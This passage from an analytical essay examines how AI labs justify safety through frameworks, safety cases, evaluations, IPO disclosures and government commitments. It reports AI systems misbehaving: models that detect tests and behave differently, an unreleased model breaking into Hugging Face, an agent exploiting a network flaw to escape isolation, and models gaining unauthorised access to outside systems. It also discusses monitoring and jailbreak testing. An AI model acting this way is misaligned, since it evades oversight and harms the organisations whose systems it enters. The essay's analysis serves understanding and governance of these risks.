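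Calling this an appeal to industrial worth is an interpretation based on the labs' vocabulary ("evaluations", "thresholds", "mitigations") and the evidence they offer. An expert could check each step of the labs' argument, and a bad measurement would count against it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, so careful work can make it very small. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already turned this idea into a procedure in 2023, recommending that companies specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a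 non-profit that tests AI models, lists similar plans among the features that companies' policies share, along with the intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

### Biological weapons in four safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

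At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen requests and answers for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Outsiders can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. At the higher threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong over a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry adopt protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to beat, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't.

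Anthropic's experts assess all this in a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weak points in their reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, after deciding. At least 200 employees can read the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review.

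The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work differently. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In a separate document on legal requirements published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

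Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version from September 2025, sets tests to give a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level, which leaves time to prepare. Meta's scaling framework grew out of a February 2025 policy in which staff first describe a harmful scenario, such as moderately skilled people producing a known weapon, and then ask how much closer a model would bring them to carrying it out.

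| Framework | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Replaces scarce specialists in making new ones | Classifiers, vetted access, attacks by testers, protection against theft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": helps novices make known weapons | "Critical": helps experts make new ones, or does the whole job without people | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
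| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm | None | A safety case before general release | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High": brings attackers significantly closer to a described attack | "Critical": uniquely makes such an attack possible | No release at High, no further development at Critical | Senior managers |

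All these thresholds depend on comparing what people could do with a model to what they could do without it. For its new weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year keeps the standard from slipping. If a lab instead compared its model with whatever its rivals were already selling, each new model would seem to add little, even as the total danger grew. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

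### Safety cases

A threshold shows staff when they need stronger safeguards, but not whether the safeguards they have built are strong enough. Developers write a safety case to show that their safeguards are sufficient, and reviewers look for flaws in it.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and co-authors published an early guide to safety cases for AI, which sorts the possible arguments into four types. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. A lab whose model fails simple virology questions can use the first argument. Once the model answers them well, the lab has to show that its classifiers would catch people trying to misuse it, which is harder to test.

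Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, drawing respectively on experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers had designed adversarially, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. In each of these four, Anthropic rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

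So the conclusion is stronger than any of the claims supporting it, which is reasonable if those claims would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in four. If the misses are independent, all four checks miss it once in 256 times (0.25⁴). But if a single cause defeats every check, such as a model that hides its aims whenever it suspects a test, the chance that all four miss it is still one in four. Reviewers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure as well as judge each claim separately. One plausible shared cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

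The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers the Claude model family. A capable reviewer can catch mistakes, but under Anthropic's own policy, once AI can automate research, analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued for requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of capability brings new complexity.

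In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 explains how the argument changes between stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think the model's good behaviour can yet prevent harm on its own. When staff use the model, it has access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's behaviour and on classifiers. Before release, outside testers examine the most capable models. If the evidence falls short at any stage, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model. In Clymer's terms, OpenAI's argument moves from control towards trustworthiness as more people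 gain access.

### What a test can miss

Researchers can run an uplift trial to learn whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. One group plans the work with ordinary internet access, another group also uses the model, and experts grade the plans. Nobody makes a weapon, so researchers use the quality of the plans as a proxy for the real danger.

Suppose each group has 20 people, and three produce a workable plan without the model and six with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the lab has neither shown that the model is dangerous nor ruled it out. If the model made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put six or more of them in the model group about 23% of the time. A larger trial would help, but it would take longer, and the next model may be ready before the lab finishes grading.

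Testers can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. It also admitted that its evaluations in one domain could not establish the safety margin its policy called for, because its methods did not allow it to predict confidently how capabilities would grow.

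OpenAI's underestimate had worse consequences. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI responded as engineers usually do, by adding monitoring. The new system samples every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed.

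Labs can correct such mistakes without giving up their method. A model that detects tests is a bigger problem, because its behaviour under test no longer shows how it behaves elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test. The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an early example in AI, reporting that the model sometimes wrote that someone seemed to be testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with detecting tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

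The labs have partial answers. One was Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because researchers who look inside a model don't have to rely only on its behavior. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of its employees' real programming sessions to see what a new model would do in them. Such sessions are presumably harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Both labs also monitor models in use. Monitoring can catch what a test missed, but only after staff or customers have the model, so it can't have justified the decision to give it to them.

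### Thresholds that move

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic concedes that it can't say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It instead asks developers for "a strong argument".

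That is a large concession, since thresholds originally appealed to people because a company would bind itself before it had a product to sell. Anthropic replies that defining thresholds precisely at an early stage would give false precision. It has revised its definitions as it learned more, and in May 2026 it changed the threshold for new biological weapons to match the threat better. Anthropic publishes the versions with a log of changes, so outsiders can compare them, but they can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it understood the danger better or because a model was getting close to it.

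A list of thresholds can leave out dangers that influence a lab's decisions. In one of its best-known safety decisions, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos partly because of the model's hacking ability, yet the July version of its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI does have such a threshold, and it worked more or less as intended. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. By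 then, however, the company had decided to rewrite the framework. According to Constantin, most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

A numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its example, a normal period brings three times more computing and three times better algorithms, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time. To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

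In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's earlier threshold for AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

Labs often deal with such doubts by acting as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same two months later with its ChatGPT agent. By December, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, Coulton reported for Bloomberg (*OpenAI*, 2025). This is a good response to an inconclusive test because a lab that is too cautious loses only some money and convenience. But it depends on having stronger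 safeguards ready. If a lab can't rule out that a model has crossed the highest threshold and doesn't know which safeguards would be enough, the cautious choice is not to release the model.

### Showing that the safeguards are enough

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for testing its biological safeguards. By January 2027, it aimed to find jailbreaks of its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company was only moderately confident that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September.

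The goal had a deadline and a comparison that staff chose in advance, so Anthropic could have failed publicly. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison was with bug bounty hunters, although the goal was partly to stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Finding more security holes than before also doesn't show that few remain.

Suppose testers make 3,000 varied attempts to get a recipe for a weapon and all of them fail. A common rule of thumb in statistics, three divided by the number of attempts, gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below one in 1,000. A million malicious attempts could still produce up to 1,000 successes. The rule also assumes that real attackers try the same sorts of things as the testers, but attackers have good reason to try something else. Engineers testing an aircraft wing don't have this problem, because the wind doesn't adapt to the wing's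 weaknesses.

Labs therefore use several safeguards and expect some to fail. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) used a faulty network setting in OpenAI's isolated training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and added two independent barriers. It now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

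The episode supports the case for several layers, since one caught what another had let through. It also shows that engineers can work on shortening a time like two and a half hours without first arguing about principles. But the figures don't show how often an escape goes unnoticed, and a safety case for the isolation would need an estimate of that.

### Outside grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

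Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the frameworks could improve considerably without inventing anything new. They had the most room to improve in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. For risk analysis the figures were 39% and 17%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

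A score of 34% doesn't measure how safe a company's models are. The researchers graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They took their standard from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study also dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

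Their specific findings are more useful than the totals. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, which fits the history of the missing cyber threshold. Many kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the largest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity.

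The final step of the industrial argument is weaker when a lab hasn't stated how much risk it will accept. Suppose a lab said that it would accept at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model enables an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Engineers could use that figure to calculate how often the classifiers may fail, and critics could dispute the figure. The SaferAI researchers recommend this kind of link between a measured level of danger and the measured level of protection it requires. Without it, a lab's statement that its safeguards are sufficient means only that the people who made the decision thought so.

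### Judgement where measurement runs out

Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Staff can estimate how often a classifier fails, but they have no test for how many earlier medical discoveries would make up for a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. These people may judge well, but their authority to decide comes from their positions, not from test results.

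Other industries use independent officers and auditors to keep commercial pressure out of safety judgements. SaferAI researchers found few of them at the 12 AI companies they scored. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic has since promised a yearly outside review, but the reviewers will check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe.

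The labs don't claim that better tests will make judgement unnecessary. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and proposes that outside bodies eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

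Embedded evaluators would address the suspicion that a lab grades its own work too kindly, which in Boltanski and Thévenot's terms is a complaint about how the lab ran the test. They could find a badly designed trial or a commercially inconvenient result. But they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should have to accept, and a lab that relied on them to settle that question would be answering a civic objection with a technical argument.

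## Market worth: safety as something customers and investors pay for

AI labs and their supporters argue that customers prefer safe models, so a careful lab sells more. They also argue that safety prevents losses from accidents, lawsuits and new regulation, and that commercial success pays for safety research and gives a lab influence over the rest of the field.

Different evidence would count against each claim. The first fails if customers choose cheaper or less restricted models, and the second fails if safety costs more than the losses it prevents. The third fails if a lab becomes very rich but spends the money on something else.

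### The prospectus and the share sale

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic links its status as a public benefit corporation to its commitment to AI safety. It adds that the interests it must balance include those of the people its conduct affects. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the section on risks has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

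Anthropic says these risks "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Classifying this as market worth is an interpretation based on the words "brand", "business" and "financial condition". Anthropic lists "reputation", which alone would suggest fame, among the things that affect its earnings. Commercial wording is normal in a prospectus, so it doesn't show that the company cares only about money.

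Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It was the largest stock-market debut on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the public sale at about $93.5 billion. Early reports of about $81 billion left out the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

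The price is weak evidence that investors value safety, because they were also buying a company with fast-growing revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the duty to balance profit with public benefit might lead some investors to discount the stock. A high price doesn't rule out such a discount, because there is no identical company without the duty to compare it with. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tried to sound like a normal company. If he is right, some investors may have bought the shares without expecting much restraint.

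### Whether customers pay for safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that a severe accident could damage business customers' trust, but also that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could harm its customer relationships and competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also calls its safeguards "incomplete" and says that people have circumvented them before.

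An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But customers may have chosen Claude for its programming skills rather than its safety. To find out, researchers would need to offer buyers two equally capable models at the same price, one of them safer, or measure how much more buyers would pay for the safer one.

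Evidence about customers who leave suggests that price and quality matter a great deal. Axios quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to unpopular Claude models, problems over data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He didn't mention customers looking for a safer product. His account suggests that a reputation for safety won't keep customers if a competitor's model works better. It hardly shows that they are indifferent to safety, since it is one observer's explanation and Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months.

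OpenAI and Google also offer business customers protection from ordinary business risks. OpenAI promises that, by default, it won't train its models on their data. In late 2023, both companies promised to cover many business customers' legal costs if they were sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, and Anthropic soon did the same. Legal protection is easy to sell because customers would otherwise pay these costs themselves, and easy to test because they can see whether the lab pays.

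Google's parent, Alphabet, has long given shareholders a shorter version of Anthropic's warning. In its annual report for 2018, it said AI products could raise ethical, technical and legal problems that might hurt its brands and reduce demand. This was one risk among many for Alphabet, which earned most of its revenue from advertising. In September, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that OpenAI was still leaning towards a listing in 2027. A private company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, so outsiders know less about what OpenAI tells its investors.

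### Reliability and protection from disaster

Suppose a vaccine company is choosing a model for its laboratory staff. One model gets a dilution wrong once in 200 calculations and the other once in 5,000. The staff soon notice the ruined batches, and the company pays more for the second model. An engineer would also rank the second model higher, so we can't tell from the choice whether market or industrial worth decided it.

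Suppose a vaccine company is choosing between two models that calculate equally well, but one has a strict classifier against biological weapons. The classifier blocks nearly every attempt to get help with a dangerous virus, but also one in 50 of the company's legitimate questions. An engineer testing for misuse ranks this model higher, but the company's purchasing manager ranks it lower because the staff lose time and gain nothing they wouldn't otherwise have. The manager may fear epidemics, but this one purchase would hardly change the risk, and everyone else would share the benefit without paying.

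The two kinds of worth lead to opposite conclusions here. Dilution errors and blocked attacks both count as measured performance, but only the errors affect what the customer will pay. A lab can learn about the errors from its sales figures, but not about an epidemic that its classifier prevented, though it will certainly hear about the questions the classifier blocked.

Labs can reduce the conflict by exempting trusted users, as Anthropic's safety framework allows. The vaccine company would then get its answers and might stop complaining, but it still wouldn't be paying for the protection that the classifier gives everyone else.

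### Losses that safety prevents and causes

Investors can accept the second argument even if no customer asks for a safe model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says a severe accident could lead to losses including liability, regulatory costs and lost trust. Spending on safety then makes sense as long as it costs no more than the expected losses it prevents.

It is harder to say whether a particular delay is worth the money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from an amended version of the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. That is about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a two-month delay would cost about $1.1 billion in sales. If all of that would have been profit, which is a generous assumption, the delay would have to reduce the chance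 of a $100 billion loss by about 1.1 percentage points to pay for itself through avoided losses alone. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare accident that precisely, so managers on either side of the decision can produce a calculation in their favour.

A delay may also save money. Primack mentions a "cynical argument" that slower releases could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing. The argument has some merit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing. But the company also has long-term computing commitments of $895.4 billion. According to Mills, some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A long pause could therefore leave Anthropic paying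 for machines it doesn't need. Anthropic had paused releases by 30 November, eleven days after its shares started trading, so shareholders may soon learn how expensive this is.

Insurance could make safety pay more directly. Insurers charge careful companies less, so a careful company saves money every year, even if no accident happens. However, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If no insurer will cover the worst accidents, a careful lab has no premium to reduce, and its only financial reward for preventing them is avoiding its own losses.

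Anthropic also tells investors that its views on safety might cause losses. In its prospectus, it warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. A dispute with the Pentagon could also lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. This complicates the claim that safety protects a company from regulators, because Anthropic's support for safety rules could itself get the company into trouble with them.

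Even so, Anthropic says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups. It may value something more than the money at stake, or it may expect the rules it supports to burden its competitors more than itself. The latter is an accusation usually called regulatory capture, and Primack remarks that anyone who believes it will probably want to buy the stock. The prospectus fits both explanations equally well.

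Honesty about danger can also cost a lab money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic warns its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". In the same prospectus, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A lab that looks hard for problems and publishes what it finds gives future plaintiffs evidence. A lab that only wanted to avoid losses would sometimes do better not to look, at least until someone else found the problem.

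### A model of who invests in safety

Economists can examine these incentives without knowing anyone's motives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. A chatbot makes an agency cheaper to run, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, in which case the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine.

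In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms next decide how much extra safety training to do, and finally how much to produce. Everyone tries to maximise profit, and only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

Tsoy writes each firm's cost per unit as *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The first term, *a*, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The second is the extra cost from imperfect training, which shrinks as the data grow. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves this extra cost. A firm's own data usually help it more than the provider's data do, because a firm such as a travel agency can collect examples that fit its business.

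Tsoy's main result is that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. To illustrate this with his formulas, take two firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1) in a market of a billion consumers, none of whom would pay more than a dollar per unit. Each unit costs either firm 40 cents, including accidents and the access fee, and each firm earns $57.6 million. Safety work costing $25 million would reduce the unit cost to 30 cents.

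| Who does the safety work | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $57.6 million | $57.6 million |
| Firm A only | $61.0 million | $51.4 million |
| Both firms | $53.4 million | $53.4 million |

Firm A gains by doing the safety work alone, partly because it takes business from firm B. Firm B then does better by following than by staying behind. At least in this case, competition makes the service safer and cheaper for customers, but leaves both firms with less profit than they started with.

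The provider, by contrast, benefits only through the fees it can negotiate. Suppose it could do safety training for $30 million that would be worth $10 million to each of five firms. If it can bargain for only half of that value, it would get back $25 million, so it skips the training, even though the firms would have gained $50 million. Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest because the firms keep part of the value of its safety work.

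Frontier labs are the providers in this model, so the result is less comforting for them than for travel agencies. The model covers only accidents that become rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His main version has a single provider, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another. Competition might push them to make chatbots more reliable, as it does the travel agencies, but the model doesn't show that it would push them to prevent an epidemic.

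### When other people bear the harm

The firms in Tsoy's model spend on safety because accidents cost them money. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that the prospectus likewise treats harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. In his register of 103 AI risks, he asks who was harmed, and his examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. Such a person can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't a customer.

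A company can spend too little on safety when other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The disaster would do $500 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $20 billion in lawsuits and lost sales. Lowering the chance by 0.0009 saves the company an average of $18 million a year and saves society as a whole $450 million. A company that considers only its own money won't buy the safeguard, even though the benefit to society is more than eleven times the cost.

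The company would adopt the safeguard if it had to bear about $44 billion of the damage, since the safeguard would then pay for itself. Lawmakers could make labs liable for more of the harm they cause. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, because its shareholders lose nothing more from damage beyond that. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but it would fail for the catastrophes that Anthropic doubts insurers can cover.

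Lawmakers can instead require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, such rules increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A lab could reasonably cite these effects when arguing about how strict a rule should be. They would be a weaker argument against having any rule, because the people who would be harmed by a disaster don't share in the profits.

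### Money and influence as benefits to safety

The third argument is that a lab that earns a lot from programming tools can spend some of that money on research that nobody would buy, so it doesn't depend on customers wanting protection from disasters. The lab can also study the most capable models because it builds them, and its competitors and lawmakers may listen to it more than to a small research institute.

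Investors can check the first step of this argument in the accounts. Anthropic received most of the $119.5 billion from the share sale, and Mowshowitz calculates that it already had $131 billion on hand. To check the next step, they would need to know how much of this money pays for safety research and what the research achieves. Experts cited in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

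There is some evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. Primack reported in September that Anthropic had pledged to let outsiders evaluate its models and suggested pacing its releases, and that OpenAI had done the same. But both companies were facing the same public alarm about AI, so OpenAI might have acted without Anthropic's example. Primack also thought that Anthropic might present its listing as good for safety, because public companies have to disclose more. The four break-ins partly support that argument. Chakravorti's complaint still applies, though, because investors' lawyers have little reason to demand information about harms that will never cost investors money.

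The larger difficulty is that commercial success depends on increasingly capable models. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best ones, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted by Mills. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Building more capable models therefore funds safety research but may also increase how much of it is needed.

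Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If other labs would have built equally dangerous models just as quickly, its success adds safety research and little danger. If its competition makes everyone move faster, the research also has to make up for the lost time. A share price can't show which is true, since investors profit from Anthropic's growth in both cases. The seven companies that bought shares privately include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also earn money when AI labs buy more computing power.

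## Civic worth: safety as an obligation to the public

Market reasons mean little to people who buy nothing from an AI lab but could die in an epidemic that its model helped someone start. A lab can offer them a civic justification, the argument that a decision serves everyone's interest under enforceable rules that bind everyone.

An obligation to the public can be enforced, unlike benevolence, where a company does good by its own choice. Suppose a factory owner fits a filter to her chimney because she cares about the neighbours. She may later remove it, and they can only ask her not to. If a clean-air law requires the filter, any of them can call an inspector, whether or not she cares about them. Benevolence can still do more good than a law, since a generous owner may buy a better filter than the law requires.

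A critic can refute a civic claim by showing that the rule exempts somebody, or that nobody could make the company obey it.

### Promises to governments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to define the level at which a severe risk became "intolerable". They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that level.

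These promises were closer to a civic obligation than a company's own policy is, because the companies made them jointly and in front of governments. But each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders, including the public, in assessing risks, so a company that involves nobody could keep this promise by saying so.

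In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies relied little on civic reasons, even at a government event. Anthropic's representative mentioned "rigorous policies" and "extensive red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind's representative praised "scientifically-grounded conversations". Judging by these words, both statements appeal mainly to industrial worth. Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of "democratizing access to this technology", which sounds civic but refers to letting more people use the technology, not letting them vote on whether to release it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

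By late 2025, eight of the then 20 signatories had not published the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without one, including Mistral and Zhipu. It also says that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices, so these are probably the other two.

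An earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023, had a similar record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company kept its security practices secret, since the researchers counted only what companies had published. That explanation does little to support a civic claim, because the public can't hold a company to a promise it can't check. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments.

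### Testers, consultations and support for laws

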